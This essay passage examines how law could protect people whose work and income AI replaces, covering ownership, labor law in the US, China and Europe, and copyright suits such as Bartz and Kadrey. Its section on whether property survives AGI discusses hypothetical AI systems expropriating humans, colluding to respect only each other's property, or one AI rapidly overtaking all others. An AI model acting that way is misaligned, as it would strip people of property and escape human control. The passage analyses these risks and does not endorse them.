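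The arithmetic is the same whether the other owners are AI systems, firms run by AI, or other people. AI systems could be owners only if the law let them own property. Any firm whose shares belong to people counts here as owned by people. If the other owners were people, such as the founders of AI companies, humanity would still own everything, but most individuals would own very little of it.

The land column is the most doubtful part of the example. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for at most about 5 percent of world income, and they see little sign that this share is rising. They note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They think land could stay cheap for a long time, until robot factories and solar panels start to fill the space. Alexander expects land on Earth to become much more valuable if humanity multiplies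 and spreads through space, since nobody can make more of it. Land wanted for data centers or power plants could become expensive much sooner than pasture.

### The aristocrats' mistake

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the history of Europe's landed aristocrats is a test of whether people can rely on living as owners. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital in Europe and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries of its start, they had become a minor force, even in countries that had no political revolution. This happened even though they had seemed well placed to own the new factories, canals and railways, which needed enormous investment.

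Millidge explains this partly by the changing form of capital. Wealth had meant farmland, but factories could earn much more and expand much faster. An aristocrat could in principle have sold land and bought a piece of every new business, as an investor today might buy an index fund, but most of the growth came from new firms that were hard to identify in advance. Many industrialists borrowed a little, bought one mill and paid for the next out of profits, so outsiders could not invest. Index funds have a similar weakness today because they hold established public companies and miss most startups.

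Owners also struggled to capture the value that others created with their property. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. But they had little idea what a factory on the same land would earn, and they had to compete with each other for the tenant, so much of the gain went to the industrialist. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way, by knowing more than the people who finance them.

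The original owners' share of wealth shrinks over time even if newcomers capture only a little of the growth, but the speed depends heavily on how much they capture. If newcomers captured 1 percent of the added wealth each time the economy doubled, it would take about 138 doublings to halve the original owners' share. But Millidge suspects that established owners capture less than half of the new value. If newcomers took half of it, the original owners would have three quarters of all wealth after one doubling and a tenth after eight. Eight doublings would take almost two centuries in an economy that grows 3 percent a year, but only eight years in one that doubles every year.

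Critics reply that the heirs of the aristocracy are still rich. Some are, especially those whose ancestors owned land under a growing city. But people tend to notice the families who kept their estates, and the British peerage is a poor sample of Europe's nobility. England and Scotland had only about 320 peers between them when they united in 1707, whereas Europe had three or four million nobles later in the century, many of whom lost their estates to revolutions and land reforms.

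A better reply is that relative decline can come with a large absolute gain. Millidge accepts this and thinks that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz would happily accept a world in which everyone is a thousand times richer and nobody ages, even if other people own galaxies, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. The aristocrats' story is fairly reassuring about living standards but not about influence.

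The comparison could also fail because aristocrats had to rely on other people to run the new businesses, and those people had ambitions of their own. If an aristocrat who owned a hundredth of the country's wealth had also commanded a hundredth of its inventors and managers, all loyally working to make the aristocrat richer, that wealth would have passed to others much more slowly. Well-aligned AI agents, which reliably do what their owners want, could give people this advantage, provided the agents are as capable as those working for rival owners and small savers have access to the same investments. Without loyal agents, ownership may bring little influence even before it shrinks. Millidge points out that investors already have limited control over managers who understand the business better than they do, and AI managers could widen that gap.

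### When the law changes the rights themselves

In the table above, every title deed stays valid and the owners lose ground only because others grow faster. Legislatures can also revise property rights by taxing wealth, limiting inheritance or redistributing land. The aristocrats lost ground for both reasons. After Britain repealed its tariffs on imported grain in 1846, its landlords eventually had to compete with grain from the American prairies, and from 1894 Parliament taxed their estates at death. Competition therefore explains only part of their decline, which makes it weaker evidence for Millidge's argument.

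Changes to property rules could help people who have lost their jobs. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that democratic governments would tax the largest fortunes. Voters may tolerate billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but they might be less generous to immortal billionaires who do nothing. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, which could fund cash incomes or shares held by every citizen. They accept that the tax would slow growth, but their main worry is that capital would move to countries that don't tax it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100 percent return, this would take a year.

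A tax can also force people to give up what they own. If the price of land tracked total wealth, a 1 percent tax on the $250,000 plot would rise from $2,500 a year to about $61,000 by year 30, without any change in the rate or anyone breaking the law. The family's tax bill would have grown 24-fold, but its wealth only 4.5-fold. A legislature could exempt family homes, but it might not if it answered mainly to the owners who wanted the land.

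### Would property survive AGI?

All of this assumes that somebody still enforces property rights. Trammell and Patel's essay drew criticism for mostly taking that for granted. Mowshowitz listed the essay's unstated assumptions, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that the law protects their property without limit, even when it amounts to whole galaxies. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares relying on human title deeds in a world with superhuman AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

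Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that economists who assume secure property after AGI are also assuming an answer to who will govern, usually without saying so. A property right is often just an entry in a database that a government or company maintains. It has force because the state can notice violations and is able and willing to stop them. Kulveit mocks people who stop believing that their labor will always be valuable but then put the same faith in their AI shares.

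Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the most developed argument that property would survive. It argues that if AI systems also owned property, they would have a selfish reason to leave people's alone. An AI system that helped expropriate humans would have to fear being next, and investment would collapse if others shared that fear. Assadi's example is Alaska, which holds about $1 trillion in wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

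In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi says that people could live purely on income from what they own, even if their work is no longer useful. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* but, according to Assadi, they expect AI systems to want human labor.

Assadi says the argument fails in two cases. In the first, a single AI overtakes everyone else within days and so does not need to reassure anyone. In the second, AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly, so they either don't need property rules to avoid conflict with each other or can agree to respect only each other's property. Assadi thinks neither case is likely, because AI systems would still have secrets and trouble binding themselves to promises. At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. People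 who expect AI to take over AI research soon would put it much higher.

The most serious problem for Assadi is that AI systems might respect only each other's property. Alaskans are citizens like other Americans, so an attack on them would alarm everyone. But owners may feel much safer when the victims belong to a group they could never join. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, whom the government drove from their land in the 1830s even though they had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But white Americans kept trading land and investing with confidence. Their property system survived the expropriation, and Mowshowitz expects the same to happen if AI systems turn on human owners. Assadi's best answer is that people and AI systems may become so mixed together in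 firms and investments that nobody could easily separate their property.

Property could also survive if companies succeed in training AI systems to obey the law and the officials and investors who instruct those systems have property of their own to protect. People's property would then be about as secure as their governments. Mowshowitz thinks people could live in great comfort on the proceeds of a very small tax, but that this would be charity if they no longer had any means to insist on it.

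## What can labor law do when a job is lawfully replaced?

Employees are better placed than the owner of a toll bridge or a taxi medallion in one respect, because they have a contract with a particular employer, and legislatures have attached duties to that contract that go well beyond paying wages. Labor law therefore seems the branch of law most likely to give people a claim when something cheaper takes over their work.

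Suppose the translator had worked for a translation agency for ten years instead of freelancing, and earned $60,000 a year. The agency now gives the work to an AI service. Depending on the country, the translator might get advance notice, an explanation, a review of how the agency chose whom to dismiss, severance pay, or representation by a union that can negotiate. Some Chinese courts have gone further and ruled that replacement by AI was not a valid reason for dismissing an employee.

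### Notice and disclosure

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically prohibit. No federal law prohibits replacing a worker with software, and none requires severance pay.

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. It covers employers with at least 100 full-time employees, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. With notice, the translator earns about $10,000 for two more months of work and has some time to look for another job. If the agency has only 40 employees, or dismisses only the translator, the Act does not apply.

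Several states now want employers to disclose when AI is the reason for a layoff. New York asks about this on its layoff notices, but no employer reported AI as a reason in the first year. Giella quotes an employment lawyer who says that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts. Connecticut's disclosure rules took effect in October 2026, and bills in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

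California's governor signed the most detailed of these laws on September 30, 2026. It applies to workplaces with 75 or more people when the employer lays off at least 50 of them within 30 days (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the layoff notice must list the jobs lost, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The translator would learn why the job was cut, but would get no more money or time than in any other mass layoff.

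An earlier draft of the bill would have required 90 days' notice whenever automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Another would have given displaced workers the first chance at other jobs with the same employer, and barred the employer from dismissing them without good cause during the notice period. Legislators removed all these provisions before the bill passed.

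### Who chose, and how?

California's other new law, which applies from July 2027, covers software that employers use to help decide whom to dismiss. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, for example by looking at the employee's work or a manager's evaluation. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it used the system, and describe the employee's data on request. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

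This law regulates software that manages employees, but employers remain free to buy software that does the employees' work. If the agency's manager personally decides to replace the translator with an AI service, the law provides no remedy.

A lawsuit against Meta has the same limit. The 26 plaintiffs allege that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, and targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July 2026 Judge William Orrick declined to block their terminations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026). He identified evidence as their basic difficulty, since "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Like most US workers, they had also signed arbitration agreements, which keep disputes out of open court and rule out class actions.

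California's law should make the evidence easier to get. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a dismissal decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner, who has signed no arbitration agreement, can enforce this. But even if the Meta plaintiffs won everything they asked for, Meta could still lay off the same number of people, as long as it chose them without discriminating.

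### What must an employer negotiate?

Unionized workers can sometimes challenge a decision to replace their jobs. The National Labor Relations Act requires US employers to bargain in good faith with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that phrase covers a decision to eliminate jobs in *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964).

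Fibreboard made building materials at a plant in Emeryville, California. In July 1959, four days before its contract with the maintenance workers' union expired, the company told the union that it would hand their work to an outside contractor and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. Fibreboard expected to save about $225,000 a year. The National Labor Relations Board accepted that the company wanted to save money and did not want to break the union, but still found that the company should have bargained with the union. The Board ordered Fibreboard to bring the work back in-house and reinstate the workers with back pay.

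The Supreme Court upheld the order. It stressed that Fibreboard had invested no capital and had not changed its basic operation, since other people were now doing the same work in the same plant. Fibreboard expected to save money through fewer workers, smaller benefits and less overtime, which unions and employers regularly negotiate. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its reach. He thought employers need not bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control," such as investing in labor-saving machinery, even when those decisions put people out of work.

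The U.S. Supreme Court moved toward Stewart's view in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company employed about 35 people at a nursing home in Brooklyn and was losing money there. When the home refused to raise its weekly fee from $250 to $500, the company cancelled the contract, gave its workers three days' notice and refused their new union's request to talk. The Court held that the company had no duty to bargain over the decision to leave. Employers have to bargain over a decision of this kind only if the benefit of bargaining to labor relations outweighs its burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects of its decision, and it eventually agreed with the union on severance pay.

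The Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over automation, and an AI service has something in common with both precedents. An agency that rents translation software by the month resembles the employer in *Fibreboard* because it invests almost no capital, keeps the same customers and acts to cut labor costs. But in *Fibreboard* one group of workers replaced another, while software is closer to Stewart's labor-saving machinery. *Subcontracting and the Duty to Bargain*, a law review article, finds that many employers now have to bargain over subcontracting only when the decision depends on labor costs. If courts applied that test to software, it would often favor a union fighting an AI service. In 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the Board, arguing that a production company should have bargained before replacing union members' work with AI.

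Winning on this point would only give the translator's union the right to negotiate. An employer must share information and consider the union's proposals, but it can reject them all and go ahead once talks reach a deadlock. The remedy is also slow. The Supreme Court confirmed the Fibreboard workers' right to reinstatement more than five years after they lost their jobs. Some refusals to bargain also cost the employer little. In February 2026 the Board declined to require compensation for workers whose employer refuses to bargain while contesting a union's election victory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026). And fewer than one in ten private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

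### The Hangzhou case

A man surnamed Zhou joined a Hangzhou technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). He checked the output of AI models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated someone's privacy. The company later gave this work to language models and offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, a 40 percent pay cut. When he refused, it dismissed him, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs, and offered him 311,695 yuan. These figures come from the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company had tried to demote him because AI could do his job, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

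Zhou won the arbitration. The company sued and lost, then lost again in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in April 2026. Chinese law allows an employer to dismiss someone if the "objective" circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that it can't be carried out, and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Such a change is usually something like a merger or the company's relocation, and the court held that replacement by AI did not qualify. The court also found that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Sixth Tone puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan, though press accounts don't make clear whether this was in addition to the company's original offer.

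Arbitrators in Beijing had already explained the principle in the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection and abolished his department. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI and should have foreseen that technology would change the business, so it could not pass the risk on to the employee. A court in Guangzhou reasoned similarly about a graphic designer surnamed Wei. It awarded him 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 he had received in severance, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

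PC Gamer reports that the parties in the Hangzhou case were arguing over whether the company had laid Zhou off in the right way and how much it owed him, which is more accurate than the usual press description of the ruling as a ban on replacing workers with AI. The same Labor Contract Law expressly permits mass layoffs after "a major technological updating", in the translation by China Justice Observer (2012). This provision applies when an employer cuts at least 20 people, or more than a tenth of its staff. The employer must first try to change their contracts, consult the union or the staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the authorities. An employer may therefore be able to dismiss a whole department because of AI even if it can't lawfully dismiss one translator for that reason.

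The penalty for an unlawful dismissal is also limited. Severance for a lawful dismissal is one month's pay for each year worked, or $50,000 for the translator, with a cap for high earners. An unlawful dismissal doubles that amount to $100,000. Employees can ask to keep their jobs instead, but only if the contract can still be continued. If replacing the translator with a $1,000-a-year AI service saves the agency $59,000 a year, the agency recovers even the full $100,000 in about 20 months.

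Workers also have to bring a case to get the money. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously. People still sue, and Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labor disputes in 2025, up 62 percent from the year before.

### Consultation and social plans in Europe

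The European Union's Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 requires employers to consult workers' representatives before making large numbers of people redundant. The consultation must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to soften their effects. The employer must try to reach an agreement but can go ahead without one, normally no earlier than 30 days after notifying the authorities.

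Germany adds a right to compensation. In companies with more than 20 employees, the elected works council can negotiate over major changes, including fundamentally new working methods. It can't veto them, but it can demand a "social plan" that compensates the people who lose out. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board can usually impose a plan, though when the change consists only of job cuts, the cuts must exceed a certain size. Social plans often pay about half a month's salary for each year of service, which would give the translator $25,000.

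German judges reviewing an individual dismissal generally don't question the employer's decision to automate. They ask whether the job has really disappeared, whether the employer had another vacancy, and whether it chose fairly among comparable staff. The Beijing arbitrators also regarded automation as the employer's free choice, but concluded that the employer should therefore pay for it. This supports the view of Guang Li, a Munich-based specialist in Chinese employment law, that China's rules protect employees even more than Germany's in some respects.

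### Three years against an AI-run rival

All of these rights belong to people who already have a job, and most bind only the employer that ends it. A freelance translator has no employer that must consult them or pay severance. In the United States, freelancers who agree on minimum prices may also break antitrust law, because the exemption for unions generally covers only employees. Graduates who can't find work, who may account for much of AI's effect on employment so far, aren't covered by these rights either. A draft of California's disclosure law would have required employers to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final version only requires a state agency to report on AI and hiring by 2028.

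Employees can also lose their jobs because another company automated. Suppose the translator's agency employs 100 translators at $60,000 each, has $1 million a year in other costs and holds $5 million in reserve. It sells a million pages a year at $8 each, for a profit of $1 million. A new rival with five employees can produce a page for $2. Suppose also that the law is stricter than in any of the countries above and forbids the agency to dismiss anyone because of AI, whether its own or a competitor's.

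| Year | Rival's price per page | Agency's price per page | Pages the agency sells | Agency's revenue | Agency's costs | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | $8 | 1,000,000 | $8.0m | $7.0m | +$1.0m |
| 1 | $6 | $8 | 800,000 | $6.4m | $7.0m | –$0.6m |
| 2 | $4 | $6 | 700,000 | $4.2m | $7.0m | –$2.8m |
| 3 | $3 | $5 | 500,000 | $2.5m | $7.0m | –$4.5m |

The agency runs out of money about four months into the third year, and all 100 translators lose their jobs. If the law entitles them to severance, they have to claim it from an insolvent company. The rival never dismissed anyone, so it owes no notice, consultation or severance. Even if it had, its five employees would put it far below the American thresholds, and a German rival would be exempt from an imposed social plan for its first four years.

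China's actual rules would let the agency dismiss the translator sooner. They allow mass layoffs by a company in serious difficulty, and the Hangzhou judge contrasted AI's cost advantage with reasons he considered objective, such as the need to reduce losses. So an agency that was still profitable could not dismiss the translator just because AI was cheaper, but it might be able to once competition from a rival's AI had made it unprofitable.

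A severance rule lets the agency adapt. Suppose the agency dismisses 80 translators in the first year, pays each six months' salary, and spends $800,000 a year on an AI service that does most of the work. Its costs fall to $3 million a year, plus a one-time $2.4 million in severance. It can then match the rival's price each year, keep its customers and break even in year 3, with 20 translators still employed. A translator's choice between these laws would depend partly on the chance of being one of those 20.

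### When the strikers are not needed

Bargaining rights depend on economic pressure as well as the duty to talk. In *First National Maintenance*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the system as "collective discussions backed by the parties' economic weapons". The union's main weapon is the strike, which puts pressure on an employer by stopping production. When the agency was selling a million pages a year at $8 each, a walkout by all its translators would have cost it about $22,000 a day in sales. If an AI service could still produce 90 percent of the pages, the same walkout would cost it about $2,200 a day, while the strikers would lose as much pay as before.

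Since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, US employers have been allowed to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. Finding and training those replacements takes time, which gives a union some leverage. An AI system that already does most of the work removes that delay. A long strike may also hasten the strikers' replacement, because it gives the employer a reason to find out how much it can do without them.

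Bargaining power varies greatly between jobs. People who move cargo, care for patients or repair power lines may keep theirs for years after translators lose it, and dockworkers in the United States have used theirs to win a contract that bans full automation. Workers who are hard to replace can also strike in support of workers who are easier to replace, although US law restricts such action against companies outside the dispute. If AI could do nearly everyone's work, no group would have much bargaining power to use on behalf of others.

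### What delay is worth

Notice, severance and bargaining can help workers even though they can't preserve a job forever. The strict law in the example ruined the agency, but it kept each translator employed for about 28 months longer than immediate dismissal would have, which is worth $140,000 in wages. Together the translators received $14 million. Under the severance rule they received $6 million over the three years, including the wages of the 20 who stayed but excluding anything the others earned elsewhere. The extra money came largely from the owners' reserves and from customers who kept paying more than the rival charged. For a translator close to retirement, 28 months might be all the protection needed. A younger one could use the time to retrain, though that helps only if AI doesn't reach the new occupation too.

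Collective bargaining has also influenced how employers reorganize work. In *Fibreboard*, the Supreme Court cited a government study of 1,687 union contracts covering about 7.5 million workers. Of those contracts, 378 restricted subcontracting. In 1981 the Court noted that unions had helped struggling companies by giving technical advice, accepting lower pay or lending back part of members' wages. It used these examples to argue that employers will often negotiate without a legal duty, which is true when they want something from their workers. An agency introducing AI may want its translators to correct the system's mistakes, explain clients' preferred terminology and reassure clients about quality. While the agency needs this help, the translators can ask for retraining, a share of the savings or a promise that cuts will come only from retirements. If they wait until the system works without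 them, they will probably be negotiating only over severance.

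## Can copyright protect creators from AI works that do not copy theirs?

Copyright reaches further than labor law because an author can enforce it against any company that copies their book without permission, even one they have never dealt with. But a copyright claim requires copying, and an AI system can compete with a writer without repeating any of the writer's sentences.

### Expression, style and fair use

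Copyright covers expression, such as the words of a novel or the lines and colors of a drawing, but not ideas, facts, genres or styles. Anyone may write a romance about a duke and a governess in a famous novelist's style, as long as they write their own sentences and don't borrow the novelist's characters.

Suppose a novelist earns $40,000 a year from writing romances. A company copies her books and millions of others to train a language model, and people use the model to produce thousands of new romances that sell for a dollar each. If one of the new books reproduces her passages or closely follows her characters and plot, she can sue over that book. If the new books share only her genre and style, her only possible claim is over the copies the company made for training.

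The company will answer that this copying was fair use, a defence in American law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character
- the nature of the original, since novels get stronger protection than computer code
- how much the defendant copied, given the purpose
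- the effect on the actual or potential market for the original.

Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, called market effect the most important of the four fair use factors. Market harm counts only if the new work substitutes for the original. A cruel parody may destroy demand for a novel, but that loss doesn't count because people don't read the parody in place of the novel.

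Chhabria described three ways training might harm an author's market. The model might reproduce the author's text, so that people could read it for free. The company might deprive the author of a fee for a training licence. Or, under a theory called market dilution, the model might generate so many competing books that fewer people buy the author's, even though none of them copies it.

The argument from lost licence fees is circular. Everyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so fair use would never succeed if lost fees counted against it. Chhabria rejected the argument for that reason. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that AI companies already buy training licences, so the lost market is real. But even if an author won a fee this way, it would not solve the novelist's main problem, which is that she is losing readers.

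Authors can use the market dilution theory, which addresses lost readers, to help defeat a defence to a copying claim. The theory does not give them a right to be free from AI competition. If the company never copied the novelist's books, she has no copying claim for the theory to support, however many readers she loses.

### Two judges, two days apart

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and also bought printed books in bulk and scanned them. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

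Alsup briefly dismissed the market dilution theory. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books. According to *Training on Trial*, Bruni's legal analysis of the two cases, Alsup also found the theory too speculative and saw no causal link between the model's output and any harm to the authors' sales. The authors had not alleged that Claude's output resembled their books.

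Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey* two days later, in the same federal district. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren ignored scale, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He expected that training on protected works without permission would usually be illegal. As quoted in Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open*, he wrote that if the companies need these works as much as they say, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

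Meta won anyway. Its own expert could not get its Llama models to produce more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria said such evidence would have to address whether Llama could write whole books, whether those books would compete with the plaintiffs', and how many sales they would take. He suspected that the answers would differ between books. Romance readers might be happy with AI novels, for example, but people who wanted Sarah Silverman's memoir would not accept an AI-written substitute.

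He also asked how the threat to the authors would compare with the threat they would face if AI developers could not copy their books. This is close to the test Lemley and McKenna proposed for disruptive technologies in general, and it could remove most of a claim. Suppose AI romances cut the novelist's income from $40,000 to $20,000 a year. If models trained only on material their makers had a right to use would have cut it to $22,000, the illegal copying cost her $2,000 a year and lawful competition cost her $18,000. If those models wrote so badly that she would still have earned $38,000, the illegal copying cost her $18,000 and lawful competition cost her $2,000.

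How much copying harmed a novelist depends on whether the AI model is compared with one trained without her books or one trained without anyone's. A model trained on millions of books would be almost as good without hers, so copying her work alone did her almost no harm. The harm comes from copying everyone's books. Fair use law partly accounts for this, because judges also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. The novelist can therefore point to the effect of large-scale copying, although she can sue only over her own books.

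### What the $1.5 billion paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library. US law lets owners of registered works claim between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending on how culpable the infringer was, without proving lost sales. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which eventually covered roughly 482,000 books at about $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. Damages for that many books could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the settlement money equally by default.

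The settlement was among the largest in US copyright history, but it paid for piracy, not for competition from Claude. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought a $20 copy of each book, scanned it and trained the same model would owe the authors nothing more, and the model would compete with them just as much. Authors whose books were not in the pirate libraries, or who had not registered their copyright in time, got nothing.

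### An AI company that lost

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* comes closest to showing that copyright can stop a competitor whose product shows its customers no copied material. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million decisions, which are free for anyone to use.

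A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train Ross's legal search tool. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, which the contractor had rated for relevance. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross's customers saw only passages from court decisions, not the headnotes. The trial judge nevertheless found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

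The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

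She called the Ross case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's system only retrieved existing text and created no new expression, so it was not generative AI. A company with a generative model, such as OpenAI, can argue that a model which drafts emails, translates and writes code has a different purpose from a novel. Ross could hardly claim a different purpose, since its tool, like Westlaw, helped lawyers find decisions.

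Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Madigan (2026) gives the copyright owners' reading in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to a text when its idea can be expressed in very few ways. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

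The ruling helps copyright owners because it shows that an AI company can be liable for copying in training even if its product never displays the copied material. But the ruling does not protect Westlaw from competition itself. If Ross had paid lawyers to write 25,000 questions directly from the court decisions, it could have sold the same search engine and taken the same customers.

### The fight over "ordinary competition"

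The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen or more combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He had not ruled by late November.

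People and groups outside the OpenAI copyright litigation filed 56 amicus briefs to offer the court their arguments. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. The US government supports the AI companies. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

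The Association of American Publishers argues that its members could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of AI books "built on the backs of their own works". Unions in the creative industries quote an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about losing sales on Amazon as the company's models improved. On this view, AI companies have used authors' books to build systems for replacing them. If judges ignore that, people will have less reason to write, even though copyright exists to encourage writing.

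Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favors broad fair use (and Kang's employer), answers that market dilution is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, uses the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels. It argues that copyright gives her no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from hers, even if readers choose them over her books. Authors Alliance also warns that a rule designed for AI would be applied to other uses. If a writing teacher photocopied short stories for a class, for instance, a court might treat the students' later success as a reason to find the copying unfair.

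The defendants are right that Quinn could not stop the AI romances, but the publishers object to how the AI companies became able to produce them. An ordinary competitor does not begin by copying a rival's entire catalogue. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. Cornell's account of competition wrongs supports a similar conclusion if the copying was unlawful. If it was fair use, the publishers have suffered only harm from competition.

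Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative, collective harms of this kind. He seems right about the remedy, because copyright pays the owners of the works a company copied, but the people who lose sales to AI novels also include authors whose books were never in the training data and authors who haven't published anything yet.

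### Do AI works take readers and clients?

A 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon bears directly on Chhabria's questions. They had writers trained in graduate creative writing programs and three leading AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing who or what wrote them.

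When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, both for faithfulness to the author's style (an odds ratio of 8.16, where 1 would mean no preference) and for quality (1.87). Ordinary readers' preferences moved in the same direction. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, about 99.7 percent less than a professional writer would typically charge, though this excludes the cost of the human work needed to turn raw output into a finished book.

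This is good evidence that copying a particular author's books can make a model a better substitute for that author, and it gives authors a promising answer to Chhabria's question about a world without copying. But readers judged short passages and did not buy anything. A novel also needs a plot that holds together for 300 pages, and many people choose books because of who wrote them. The advantage from copying one author's books might also shrink if newer models can write as well from a prompt alone.

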